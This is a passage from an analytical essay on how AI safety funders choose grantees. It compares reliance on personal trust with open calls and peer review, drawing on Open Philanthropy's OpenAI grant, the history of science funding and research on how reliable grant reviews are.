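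For example, suppose that one applicant in five is good, and that Ann approves of 80% of the good ones and 40% of the others. Her approval doubles the odds that an applicant is good, from 1:4 to 2:4, so the probability rises from 20% to about 33%. If Ben is equally accurate and judges the applicant independently, his approval doubles the odds again, and the probability reaches 50%. If he only repeats Ann's opinion, it stays at about 33%.

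In a small field where people share offices and friends, a dozen endorsements may come from two or three original opinions. Alfrink's start-up approached four funders and found that three deferred to the fourth, so it had access to only one opinion. Knowing the people involved can help a grantmaker work out who got their view from whom, but it also makes it more likely that she got her own view from the same people.

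**Appraisals by people qualified to judge experts.** Goldman includes degrees and other credentials here because established experts award them. A well-connected grantmaker can also ask a senior researcher, much as Habryka relied on other alignment researchers' enthusiasm for Alex Turner's work. But in a pre-paradigmatic field, senior researchers disagree about what good work is, and the grantmaker has to choose which of them to ask.

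To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies. A grantmaker who knows an applicant personally can learn a great deal about the applicant's motives, such as whether the applicant would admit that a funded project had failed. But the grantmaker also has an interest of her own, because turning down a friend is more unpleasant than turning down a stranger. Goldman was more worried about biases that a whole field shares, because an outsider will hear the same bias from everyone she asks.

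Goldman thought an expert's past success might be the best evidence available to a novice. Most people today cannot work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something the rest of us do not. Similarly, a grantmaker can check whether a researcher correctly predicted that a safety test would miss a certain kind of failure. Theoretical alignment work produces fewer predictions like this. A friend may remember that an applicant predicted that a once-popular approach would fail but forget the applicant's bad predictions, and a stranger can't check her memory.

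Goldman uses this last source to stop the regress. Novices can identify a few experts from successes that anybody can see, then rely on those experts to train and assess others. He called his conclusion "decidedly mixed", because novices often lack access to the relevant record. For a funder, his argument implies that a chain of personal recommendations deserves much more weight when it begins with someone whose success is public than when it begins with someone the funder merely knows well, such as a housemate.

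Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can do even this much when experts disagree persistently. He argues that each of Goldman's tests requires the expertise novices lack. For instance, scientists constantly rely on one another's findings, and only someone who knows the field can tell when they rely on them too heavily. On his account, people use the tests mainly to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones.

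Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces your brake pads. If the new pads work well, you have evidence that he can fit brake pads, but little evidence that you needed new ones. Similarly, a grantmaker who has watched a friend complete three theoretical projects knows that the friend finishes what she starts, but may not know whether the projects were worth doing. If Levy is right, funders will keep finding people like their first few advisers, whether those advisers were good or bad, and may feel equally confident in either case.

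Many of Levy's examples are public controversies, such as climate change, in which some participants try to mislead. Grant applicants have less reason to fake a whole scientific literature, so arguments and past results should be more informative in grantmaking than in his hardest cases. His point about honest disagreement still applies, because well-meaning alignment theorists cannot agree on which projects matter.

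A defender of personal trust can also reply that many grantmakers are not novices. Goldman describes the philosopher Philip Kitcher's account of how scientists judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's claims with their own views. They can then use the colleagues who pass this test to assess people they know less well. A grantmaker with research experience can do the same, and years of conversation give her many claims to compare. But someone who shares her mistakes will look reliable to her.

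The regress also gives a funder no reason to prefer a review panel to personal trust. Somebody has to choose the panel, and somebody has to decide what counts as a good answer on a marked test. But the objection does show that knowing someone well cannot by itself end the regress. At some point the funder needs evidence that the person is right about the research.

### The people a funder never meets

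Imagine a funder that supports twenty people it knows, eight of whom do good work. The funder is pleased, since most hits-based grants fail. With the same money, twelve of twenty strangers might have done good work, but they took other jobs. The funder receives disappointing reports from the grants that failed, but nothing in its files suggests that it missed the strangers.

Karnofsky acknowledged that philanthropy rarely allows a simple or quick measure of performance, and that deciding whether a grant is going well usually takes much subjective judgment. If the people who chose the grantee also make that judgment, they may well repeat any mistake they made in choosing. And if one funder provides much of a field's money, a person it overlooks may have no other source of funding.

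A newcomer can try to become known, which Habryka thought would take a few years, but this is easier for someone who can afford to live near San Francisco and has the right passport. A funder that waits for people to become known will therefore select partly for wealth and location, even if its grantmakers never consider either.

The best reply is that every method overlooks people. A funder who relies on publications will miss a talented researcher who has not published, and an open call misses everyone who doesn't hear of it. Methods should therefore be compared by how many good researchers they find per hour of grantmakers' time. Relying on acquaintance may do well by that measure because grantmakers already have much of the information about people they know. But nobody can settle whether it does without some evidence about the people the funder did not meet.

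Karnofsky also did not want to work only with people who fully shared Open Philanthropy's approach of seeking important, neglected and tractable causes, because few did and this would greatly reduce the number of people to choose from. The same reasoning applies to a funder who considers only acquaintances. If the best researcher for a grant is equally likely to be any of 200 people, and the funder knows 40 of them, there is an 80% chance that the best one is a stranger. Each acquaintance would have to be more than four times as likely as each stranger to be the best researcher before the funder would probably know that person.

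Funders can consider applicants they do not know while relying on people they trust to help judge the proposals. Open Philanthropy contributed money to an early request for proposals on AI run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Dario Amodei, a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, joined the review panel, and an Open Philanthropy staff member helped with logistics. Applicants did not need to know anyone at Open Philanthropy to be considered.

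### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Amodei also appears in the best-documented case of personal ties around an AI grant. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old, $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money.

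According to a two-sentence "Relationship disclosures" section near the end of the page, Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and "live in the same house as Holden", and "Holden is engaged to Dario's sister Daniela".

Elsewhere on the page, Open Philanthropy presented its closeness to OpenAI as an advantage. It described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us". It also expected "informal relationships" between the two staffs, and offices in the same city, San Francisco, to help them communicate productively.

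Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with a company or other non-academic group that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It judged that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best, largely on the advice of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI. It did not say whether those two had given this advice, or whether anyone without personal ties had approved the grant. Knowing both would help a reader judge whether these ties biased the decision. Open Philanthropy did consult several other organisations, including AI labs and safety groups.

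The personal ties were less likely to distort Open Philanthropy's view of OpenAI's competence than its belief that OpenAI's leaders would listen on safety and that Karnofsky's presence would make a difference. Outsiders could see that OpenAI employed strong researchers, and Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important. Few readers could check whether it would have the influence it expected. Open Philanthropy offered some notes on why the grant was so much larger than its others in the field, but thought it would be "prohibitively difficult to communicate our full thinking".

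Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a fuller one before any renewal, to assess, among other things, whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did. That was a sensible test, but much of the evidence would have to come from Karnofsky, who attended the meetings and was about to marry into an OpenAI researcher's family.

Disclosure at least let readers allow for bias themselves, but Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that since August 2017 it has generally not published ties between its staff and grantees. It also removed most old disclosures from its website, keeping a few that people had already discussed publicly or that were important to the case for a grant. It had concluded that some disclosures needlessly invaded the privacy of staff and grantees. Grantmakers still had to disclose relevant relationships to whoever approved the grant.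 Open Philanthropy repeated Karnofsky's argument against ruling out grants to people its staff knew.

The privacy concern is reasonable, especially for romantic relationships. But since then, outsiders have had no systematic way to find out what share of the money goes to people with ties to the staff.

### The 2023 dispute over grants in Berkeley

In 2023 a contributor to an online forum for effective altruists tried to show that the share was large. The contributor listed alignment organisations, all in the San Francisco Bay Area, that had received substantial funding over the previous two years, along with close relationships between their leaders and Open Philanthropy staff. The contributor concluded that a close connection to the staff greatly improved an applicant's chances and seemed almost essential, and suggested that grantmakers end up trusting only those closest to them to work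 on alignment because it is so hard.

Another participant replied that the list read as if it were complete when it was not. This participant looked up Open Philanthropy's public grants of at least $1 million for technical AI safety in 2021 and 2022:

- Redwood Research received $20.1 million in two grants.
- Professors at many universities received $14.4 million between them.
- The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, received $11.3 million.
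- Four smaller grants, including one to a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to $4.9 million.

Of two organisations often mentioned alongside these, the Alignment Research Center had received much less on the public record ($265,000), and the participant found no public grant to Anthropic.

The professors received $14.4 million, or 28%, of the $50.7 million awarded in grants of at least $1 million. That makes it hard to defend the claim that an applicant must live in the Bay Area. The weaker claim that connections help may still be true. Redwood alone received 40% of the money, and nobody counted how many of the professors knew a grantmaker.

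The same participant offered an innocent explanation for the relationships. Effective altruists who care about AI safety tend to move to Berkeley because their colleagues are there. Those who have been there longest often run research organisations or become grantmakers. They work in the same offices, go to the same parties and sometimes date each other. Almost everyone in this circle received Open Philanthropy's money, so if it refused to fund any organisation with such a tie, many of its grantmakers could hardly date within the circle.

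A grantmaker could know most of her grantees without favouring any of them. Suppose that 60 of 100 plausible applicants are her friends. If she chose ten by lottery, she would pick six friends on average. A critic who finds six friends among her ten grantees therefore cannot tell whether she favoured them without knowing how many friends she rejected, which a list of funded organisations does not show.

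But a friendship that began innocently can still influence a decision in the ways Leising and colleagues' results suggest. The explanation also strengthens the worry about people the funder never meets. If serious researchers become known by moving to Berkeley, a serious researcher who stays in Warsaw or Nairobi will be easier to overlook.

The original contributor proposed that Open Philanthropy publish, for each area, the share of funding that went to organisations whose leaders had intimate relationships with its grantmakers. This would protect privacy better than naming couples. To detect favouritism, readers would also need the corresponding share among rejected applicants. The contributor also suggested regranting, in which a funder gives many people their own budgets to distribute. The participant who had corrected the figures suspected that most regranters would be people who already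 received grants.

Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* acknowledges that close ties can give staff useful context while creating conflicts. By 2025, each grantmaker had to list family members, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and others whose interests might overlap with their grants, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team then decided which conflicts required action. The grantmaker might have to tell the other people approving the grant, have an independent reviewer evaluate it, or withdraw from the investigation.

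Karnofsky's five safeguards from 2016 did not include having reviewers with a conflict of interest withdraw. The policy lets the legal team consider how serious the conflict is and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. It may be hard to find a reviewer who understands the work and has no tie to the applicant when people share offices and go to the same parties.

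## What science funders have learned from backing people rather than projects

Some science funders back people instead of plans without relying on personal acquaintance. They choose scientists by published work, formal review or both, and then let them decide what to study. These funders can agree with Karnofsky that a funder learns little from proposals and that strict conditions discourage unusual ideas, and still ask every candidate for evidence that someone they have never met could provide.

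The best-known example is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American organisation that funds biomedical research. Economists have compared its scientists with similar scientists elsewhere. Other funders relied on officers who made a point of knowing scientists personally. The history of these funders is more relevant to the dispute in AI safety, but the evidence about their results is much weaker.

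### How the Howard Hughes Medical Institute chooses people

HHMI calls its approach "people, not projects". It hires scientists instead of giving them grants. They stay at their universities, and HHMI pays their salaries and much of the cost of their research for a renewable term. Tenn reported in *New HHMI Investigator Cohort Announced* that each of 33 new investigators would receive about $9 million over seven years. Erin O'Shea, then HHMI's chief scientific officer, said the flexibility of this funding lets people move into new areas, which is very hard with traditional funding (The Cancer Letter, 2014).

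Scientists can enter the competition without knowing anyone at HHMI. According to eCALS's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute Investigator Program competition now open* (2019), candidates at more than 200 institutions could apply directly, without a nomination from their universities. José Luis Ricón writes on his blog Nintil that applicants submit a CV and a research outline of about 3,000 words, and that HHMI interviews candidates in the later stages. When a term ends, a panel assesses the investigator's work and HHMI's scientific leaders decide whether to renew, according to UT Dallas' *Investigator Program*. HHMI sets no limit on the number of renewals.

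In the early 1990s, HHMI considered only scientists nominated by their universities, and each university could nominate very few. Judges first narrowed the list mostly by reviewing nominees' written records. They treated a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) as a sign that a nominee could manage a laboratory. They also looked for a "big hit", meaning a high-impact paper that the nominee's former supervisor had not co-authored, because it suggested that the nominee could do important work independently.

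Personal knowledge probably played a part even then. Universities nominated people whose colleagues saw them every day, and the eminent scientists on the jury must have known some of the candidates. But each nominee also needed a record that the other judges could inspect. An alignment theorist without a widely admired result would struggle in such a competition, even if a grantmaker who had argued with her for six years could see her promise.

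### The comparison with other prize-winning scientists

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tested whether HHMI's terms make scientists more creative. They theorized that people explore more when a funder tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. They compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with a control group of 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes for promising researchers.

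Before their appointments, the HHMI investigators already had on average 2.28 times as many papers in the top 1% by citations as the other group. A simple comparison after the appointments would therefore have given HHMI credit for success that came before its funding.

To reduce this problem, the economists gave more weight to the controls who most resembled HHMI investigators. In a common version of this method, researchers use each scientist's record to estimate *p*, the probability that HHMI would appoint someone like them, and weight each control by *p* / (1 − *p*). A control with *p* = 0.5 then counts nine times as much as one with *p* = 0.1. Azoulay and colleagues estimated these probabilities from high-impact papers, past NIH funding, gender, type of laboratory, degree and years since training. They then compared how the two groups' output changed over time.

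By the study's preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's total publications by 39% and publications in the top 1% by citations by 96%. A magazine essay that Ricón quotes misreported the second figure, saying the scientists were "96 percent more likely to produce breakthrough work". The figure refers to the number of highly cited papers, so a scientist who would otherwise have written five of them would write almost ten.

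The investigators also had more failures. They published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjustment for the papers' age. Azoulay and colleagues took this as evidence that the investigators were taking more risks, since a group that was merely more talented should not fail more often. The investigators' papers also used more novel keywords, and a wider range of journals cited them.

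The evidence from failures is weaker than it sounds, because the investigators published more papers of every kind. If total output rises by 39% and flops rise by 35%, the share of papers that flop barely changes (1.35 / 1.39 ≈ 0.97). A 96% rise in top-1% papers increases their share by about 41% (1.96 / 1.39 ≈ 1.41). These figures fit greater talent about as well as they fit greater risk-taking.

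### Why the effect may be too large to believe

The weighting can correct only for differences that the economists could measure. Ricón points out that their model explained just 16% of the variation in whom HHMI appointed, and he doubts that the rest was random. HHMI's judges could read the papers and interview the candidates, and they may have noticed signs of promise that do not appear in data on citations and grants.

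He compares the problem with picking fund managers. Suppose two scientists have each published four top papers in the past five years. One normally publishes four in that time, and the other normally publishes two but has been lucky. Their records look identical, but a judge who talks to both may pick the better one. If both then publish at their normal rates, the chosen scientist will have twice as many top papers as her match over the next five years, even if the appointment did nothing for her.

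This could explain why the control group's output of top papers fell after the HHMI scientists received their appointments, which the study leaves unexplained. Some of the controls may have been having an unusually good run when the comparison began. Ricón also notes that a simpler estimate in the same study put the increase in top papers at 43% instead of 96%. The economists considered this estimate less vulnerable to trends that began before the appointment, and a 43% increase would still be large.

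Azoulay and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They asked senior administrators at HHMI what the judges looked for and built the answers into their model. They also found that the two groups had worked on about equally novel topics before the appointments, so the judges had not obviously picked people who were already more exploratory. They argued that adventurous scientists could not have applied to HHMI in large numbers, because universities controlled the nominations. Ricón replies that universities knew what HHMI liked and could nominate accordingly.

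He concludes that the data are compatible with the 96% figure but do not establish it. The study does show that HHMI picked people who went on to do better than the controls. That is useful to a funder deciding how to choose grantees, whether or not the money caused the success. If Ricón's explanation is right, the result also suggests that interviews and careful reading reveal something that publication counts miss.

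### Selection, time, freedom and money

HHMI's terms differ from those of an ordinary NIH project grant, which scientists call an R01, in several ways at once. Ricón gives these figures:

| | HHMI appointment | Ordinary NIH project grant |
|---|---|---|
| Research plan | A broad outline of about 3,000 words | A specific proposal, often more than five times as long |
| Length | Seven years | About five years |
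| Chance of renewal | Over 80% | From about 30% |
| Time the scientist must spend on research | 75% | No set share |

HHMI was still appointing investigators for five years in 2013, so those in the study had shorter terms than it offers now. But they told the economists that the first review was lax, and that reviewers cared more about whether they had started uncertain projects than about what they had achieved. The second review depended much more on performance. Investigators who fail a review receive two more years of funding while they look for other support. Half of all investigators stay for at least 16 years.

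A funder therefore cannot tell from the study whether the investigators did better because HHMI chose well, funded them for longer, tolerated early failures or gave them more money. Prestige may also have helped by attracting better students to their laboratories. The controls were scientists whom prize committees had judged promising, so the study mainly compares two ways of supporting talented people who have already been identified. It provides little evidence on whether choosing by person works better than choosing by project, and none on whether a funder should know the person.

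The NIH Director's Pioneer Award also backs individuals, giving them about $700,000 a year for five years on the strength of a CV and a broad plan. An evaluation that Ricón describes compared 35 winners from 2004 to 2006 with several groups, including finalists who narrowly missed the award. Ninety-four experts rated 1,923 papers for impact and innovation, and rated the winners' work well above that of scientists with similar earlier records who had ordinary grants.

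However, if NIH had spent the award money on randomly chosen project grants, it would have produced about twice as many papers and usually more citations in total. The winners did better on the very best papers, which matter more to a hits-based funder than the total, but the evaluation gave no figures for top papers per dollar. An earlier report on the award, which Ricón also describes, found that 80% of the unsuccessful applicants pursued their idea at least in part, and 24% completely. Most had found other money or worked unfunded, so some of what the winners achieved would probably have happened without the award.

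Ricón also discusses a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which the better strategy is the opposite one, starting many projects and stopping those that show little promise early on. He objects that the model treats the supply of projects as fixed. If scientists expect a funder to stop projects early, they may never propose slow ones. This concern applies to alignment theory, where a researcher on a one-year grant has a reason to choose a problem that will produce presentable results within the year.

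It is unclear how far any funder could expand this approach. Azoulay himself doubted that HHMI's model would scale, because HHMI supports fewer than 300 people, all of whom have already succeeded. AI safety is small enough for generous long-term support, but many of its researchers are too new to have had the major independent success that HHMI's judges looked for.

### Warren Weaver at the Rockefeller Foundation

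Starting in 1932, Warren Weaver directed the Rockefeller Foundation's work in the natural sciences for more than twenty years. He used its money to bring the methods of physics and chemistry into biology, supporting researchers such as Linus Pauling, who studied the structure of proteins. Weaver named the new field "molecular biology".

Weaver also wrote notes to teach new officers how to choose people, and Ricón quotes them at length. He advised officers to visit scientists at home, and to talk with fellowship candidates in their laboratories, "sitting on stools and smoking with them", about their work, training and families. He distrusted letters of recommendation because, he explained, referees assume that other referees will exaggerate, and so exaggerate too out of fairness to their own candidates.

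Weaver's remedy was a slow one, in which officers would build close relationships with many "shrewd and hardheaded scientists" and talk with them constantly about young researchers, whether or not anybody had applied for anything. Over the years, the officers would fill their files with opinions they could check against one another. This deals with two problems that Leising and colleagues and Connelly and Ones identified, because the candidate does not choose the informants and no single opinion decides the matter.

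In Weaver's system, officers usually came to trust a scientist before the scientist applied. They built that trust as part of their job, travelling to meet scientists they did not know and keeping records that a colleague could read. A grantmaker who funds a former housemate has some of the same information, but lacks other people's accounts of the applicant and the written records.

The method had drawbacks besides the time it took. Weaver's notes refer to "young men", and women were unlikely to benefit from a network of senior men recommending their students. Weaver also described a man who was almost certainly the world's best expert on oak genetics, but who did not bathe and swore so violently that most people refused to work with him. The man had no students and no job. Weaver took this as a reason to ask about personality, but a hits-based funder might see an excellent researcher whom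 everyone else had overlooked.

Weaver also told officers to support only candidates of unquestioned excellence. He compared deciding on a fellowship to deciding whether an egg is fresh, where any hesitation means no. Karnofsky, however, expected good opportunities to divide opinion. So their advice conflicts unless an officer can be certain about a person while unsure about the person's ideas.

Admirers of the programme often point out that 18 scientists won Nobel Prizes for work related to molecular biology between 1954 and 1965, and that 15 of them had received the Foundation's support, generally many years earlier. But this count leaves out everyone the Foundation supported who achieved little. The Foundation was also one of the few large sources of money for basic research before the Second World War, when governments paid for little of it. If it had supported 80% of the leading laboratories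 in the field, for whatever reason, we would expect it to have supported about 14 of the 18 winners. To credit Weaver's judgment, we would need to know how the scientists he chose compared with those he met and turned down.

### J. C. R. Licklider at ARPA

J. C. R. Licklider relied more than Weaver did on people he already knew. A psychologist, he had taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and then worked at a nearby research company, Bolt Beranek and Newman. In 1960 he published an essay arguing that people and computers would soon solve problems together in conversation, when most users still handed in punched cards and waited hours for the result. In October 1962 he went to run computing research at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Defense Department.

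The following month, Licklider and Robert Fano, an MIT professor, discussed his plans on the train home from a conference in Virginia. Fano soon wrote a proposal, and by mid-1963 ARPA was paying for Project MAC, a large effort at MIT to let many people use one computer at the same time. Licklider also supported groups at Stanford, Carnegie Tech and Berkeley, among others. He thought of his grantees as a single community, and addressed one memo to the "Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network".

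Here trust mostly came before the proposal, which followed from a conversation between people who already knew each other. One exception was Douglas Engelbart, who worked in California and later invented the computer mouse. He approached Licklider with a written plan for using computers to extend human thinking. Licklider gave him some money in 1963, but much less than MIT received.

People credit Licklider's office with helping to create interactive computing, some of the first graduate programmes in computer science and, under his successors, the ARPANET, from which the internet grew. If that is even partly right, it is the most impressive result that defenders of personal trust can cite. A modern conflict-of-interest policy might have prevented this result, since Licklider's largest early grant went to his former university. He later returned there and became director of Project MAC in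 1968.

Licklider's success is weak evidence about how often this method works. Historians study his office because of the internet, and few people write about officials who funded former colleagues and got nothing for it. Licklider also had more to go on than knowing the researchers. MIT researchers had demonstrated a system for sharing a computer in 1961, before he arrived at ARPA, and anyone could try it and see whether it worked. Once Project MAC began, hundreds of users could complain if the system failed. A grantmaker who trusts an old friend to do agent foundations research gets no such feedback.

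Licklider also had a definite view of what the field should build, and he chose people he knew partly because they shared it. Some of his success may have come from being right about interactive computing, and a grantmaker with equally good contacts but a worse idea could have spent the same money badly.

### Donald Braben at BP

Donald Braben, a British physicist, ran a programme called Venture Research for the oil company BP from 1980 to 1990. It supported academic scientists in any subject who wanted to challenge what their field believed. Braben argued that universities had once made this possible, because until about 1970 tenured academics could usually find modest sums for any problem that interested them without first committing themselves in writing. Ricón suggests a less gloomy reason for the change, at least in the life sciences: equipment became more expensive, so more scientists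 needed grants.

Braben gave talks at universities and invited anyone with a sufficiently radical idea to get in touch, rather than waiting for his friends to tell him about promising scientists. He used no peer review, because he expected reviewers to reject any idea that contradicted their own. He and his small staff held long conversations with applicants, often over several meetings, about what they wanted to understand and why. Those who convinced him received money for about three years at a time and could change direction freely. Ricón guesses that Venture Research based its decisions 90% on the person and 10% on the project, compared with 70% and 30% for HHMI.

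Braben's trust was personal, since it rested on his own dealings with the scientists, but he formed it after they had approached him. The stranger in the two-theorist example could not have talked with Licklider on the train, but he could have written to Braben. He would then have had several hours to show how he responded to objections, which would have taken up a large part of a grantmaker's week.

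Venture Research supported roughly two dozen groups. One, led by the chemist Kenneth Seddon, worked on ionic liquids, which are salts that stay liquid at low temperatures and can replace some polluting solvents. Another studied how ants coordinate without a leader. Braben later judged that more than half of the groups had made a transformative discovery, a far higher success rate than hits-based funders expect.

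This figure is open to bias because Braben chose the scientists, championed them and then judged how well they had done. He was writing to persuade other funders to copy him, and he described the successes in more detail than the failures. Nobody followed the applicants he rejected. Some of them may have made equally important discoveries with other funding, as the Pioneer applicants' persistence suggests. In a fair test, specialists would have rated both groups' later work without knowing whom Braben had picked.

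### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving faced the same choice between searching for people and letting them apply when it launched Project Tailwind, its call for founders of AI safety initiatives, in September 2026. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, lukeprog (2025) had complained that funders received no promising applications for most of the work they wanted to see. Staff therefore began to seek out founders themselves. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) reported that this approach was very successful but took far more staff time per dollar granted, and that Coefficient Giving had closed an open request for proposals to make room for it.

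Tailwind combines an open call with a search through contacts. In *We want the world's top talent at the helm*, Coefficient Giving says it expects many of its most promising leads to come from talent scouts, rewards for successful referrals, networking and events. But it says it "won't meet every great founder" this way, and invites teams with a strong track record to come forward. Promising candidates then submit a proposal covering their record, abilities and plans. Especially strong candidates may go straight to a short meeting with staff, who aim to decide soon afterwards.

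Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists many backgrounds that the organisation finds exciting, including technical ability, expertise in machine learning research, experience founding an organisation and a record of spotting talent. An applicant whom the funder doesn't know could document most of these. Applicants can propose ideas that are not on the organisation's list of ideas, because it expects the best founders to have strong opinions. They must still explain how their work would reduce the risk of catastrophe, so Tailwind judges plans as well as people.

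According to the same guidance, founders will have little feedback on whether they are succeeding, and experts in the field disagree about "fundamental assumptions". A record of building companies may therefore be better evidence of a founder's ability to hire and manage than of their judgment in AI safety. Karnofsky similarly wrote that trust has to be specific to a subject.

An unknown applicant is still at some disadvantage. Coefficient Giving does not promise to answer every submission, and it may stop accepting them if too many arrive. It also advises founders to talk first with people who already work on their problem, partly to gain "credible supporters". This is sensible advice, but it is easier to follow for founders who already know whom to ask.

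Funders can now approve large grants too quickly to develop the kind of trust that Weaver built. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, the organisation approved $10 million to help him set up an institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. That is too little time to learn much about a person's character, but Tsimerman had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, so the organisation could rely heavily on his record. His record shows that he is an exceptional mathematician, but not whether he will choose the right safety problems.

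Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* gives grantmakers more time. It pays individuals and teams of up to three for between six months and two years to study a problem and develop a plan, starting with the security of AI systems. Specialists and Coefficient Giving's own grantmakers advise them. Admission does not guarantee later funding, but by the time a participant asks for $10 million, the grantmakers will have watched them work. Karnofsky thought this was almost the only way to judge someone, and the programme lets grantmakers do it with people they had not met before.

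### How much of Karnofsky's argument this supports

The history of science funding moderately supports the part of the case about giving researchers freedom. HHMI's investigators and the Pioneers produced unusually influential work with few restrictions on what they studied. Even the smaller estimate of HHMI's effect is large, though some of it may reflect which scientists HHMI chose rather than how it funded them. A funder who has found a very good researcher has reason to fund her for several years and let her change her mind about what to study.

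After years of practice, Weaver and Braben also thought that a well-informed officer can learn things about a person that a written application leaves out. Their experience lends the idea some support, and Ricón's explanation of the HHMI results would make sense only if judges can do this too. Nobody has measured how much either man gained from it.

These cases give much less support to the claim that funders should rely on people they already know. Licklider is the best example, but he is a single, famous case in a field where outsiders could see the results. Weaver's officers went out to meet scientists and collected many opinions about them, and Braben questioned people who had written to him. If their methods worked, a funder of AI safety should have its grantmakers spend more time getting to know strangers.

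## How far research can be judged on paper

If papers and proposals showed which applicants would do good work, a funder could save most of the time it takes to get to know strangers. The case for personal trust depends on the assumption that they do not. Researchers have tested this assumption in medicine and machine learning by giving different reviewers the same documents or by checking how the work that reviewers favoured turned out.

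### When reviewers read the same application

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement about the applications' quality in either the scores or the written critiques. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent in turning weaknesses into a score, but the method varied between reviewers, so two could find the same three faults and still give quite different scores.

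Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured reviewers' agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. So a funder who sees one panel reach consensus learns little about what another would decide.

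However, NIH had eventually funded all 25 of these applications, so the reviewers were comparing good work with good work. That lowers the usual measure of reliability even if the reviewers are as accurate as ever. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications:

reliability = *V* / (*V* + *E*),

where *V* is the variance in the applications' quality and *E* is the variance due to everything else, such as reviewers' tastes. Suppose *E* is 6. If the full pile of applications has a *V* of 4, a single review has a reliability of 0.40. If we keep only the best applications, *V* might fall to 0.5, and reliability drops to 0.08.

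Reviewers agree more when they judge a wider range of applications. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review was 0.18 to 0.29, and the reliability of an application's average score, usually from three to five reviewers, was 0.50 to 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good", the funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

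A funder probably can't fix this by finding better reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues traced only 3% of the variation in disagreement to lasting differences between reviewers, such as some being harsher than others. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed about 15% more than others, perhaps because they noticed more to argue about or received the harder applications. Reviewers with a duty to examine an application in depth disagreed slightly less. A funder of alignment theory who recruits two leading theorists may well find that they disagree.

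Reviewers judge some aspects of a proposal more consistently than others. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviews per proposal. They estimated that three reviewers give an overall score with a reliability of only 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 takes twelve reviewers for the overall score and at least 17 for a proposal's significance. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator. The researchers had replaced every name with a made-up one, so reviewers could not have been relying on friendship.

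This gives modest support to funding people rather than projects, but it doesn't support funding people you know. The support is modest because reviewers may have been counting publications and past grants, as Forscher and colleagues suspected. Reviewers who do that will agree with each other whether or not the counts predict good research.

### Whether the scores predict good research

In 2015, two economists compared the scores of more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 with the grants' results. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents.

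To check whether reviewers had achieved this just by favouring scientists with good CVs, the economists compared applicants with similar publication records, past grants, degrees and institutions. The gap in citations shrank from about 20% to about 15%. So the reviewers had apparently learned something from the proposals that was not in the applicants' records. This is the best evidence that a funder should read the proposal even when it intends to back the person.

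Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants that reviewers had placed in the top 20%, because NIH now rarely funds anything below that. Within this group, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If one grant had more citations than the median and another had fewer, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Seventeen percent of the grants with the best possible score produced no citations.

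Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers could pick out the top 20% and leave the rest to a lottery or to the funder's priorities. But scores that barely help a funder judge one grant may still help a funder that makes thousands. In their data, grants had about ten fewer citations on average for each percentile point their score was worse, and half the grants had fewer than 128 citations. Some of that difference came from the grants with the very best scores, and some may have come from trends over time that they could not remove. A grantmaker choosing between two alignment theorists cannot rely on averages over thousands of grants.

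Citations are also an imperfect measure of good research. A paper can be cited often because its topic is fashionable, and in alignment theory citation counts would partly measure which school of thought has more members.

### The same paper before two committees

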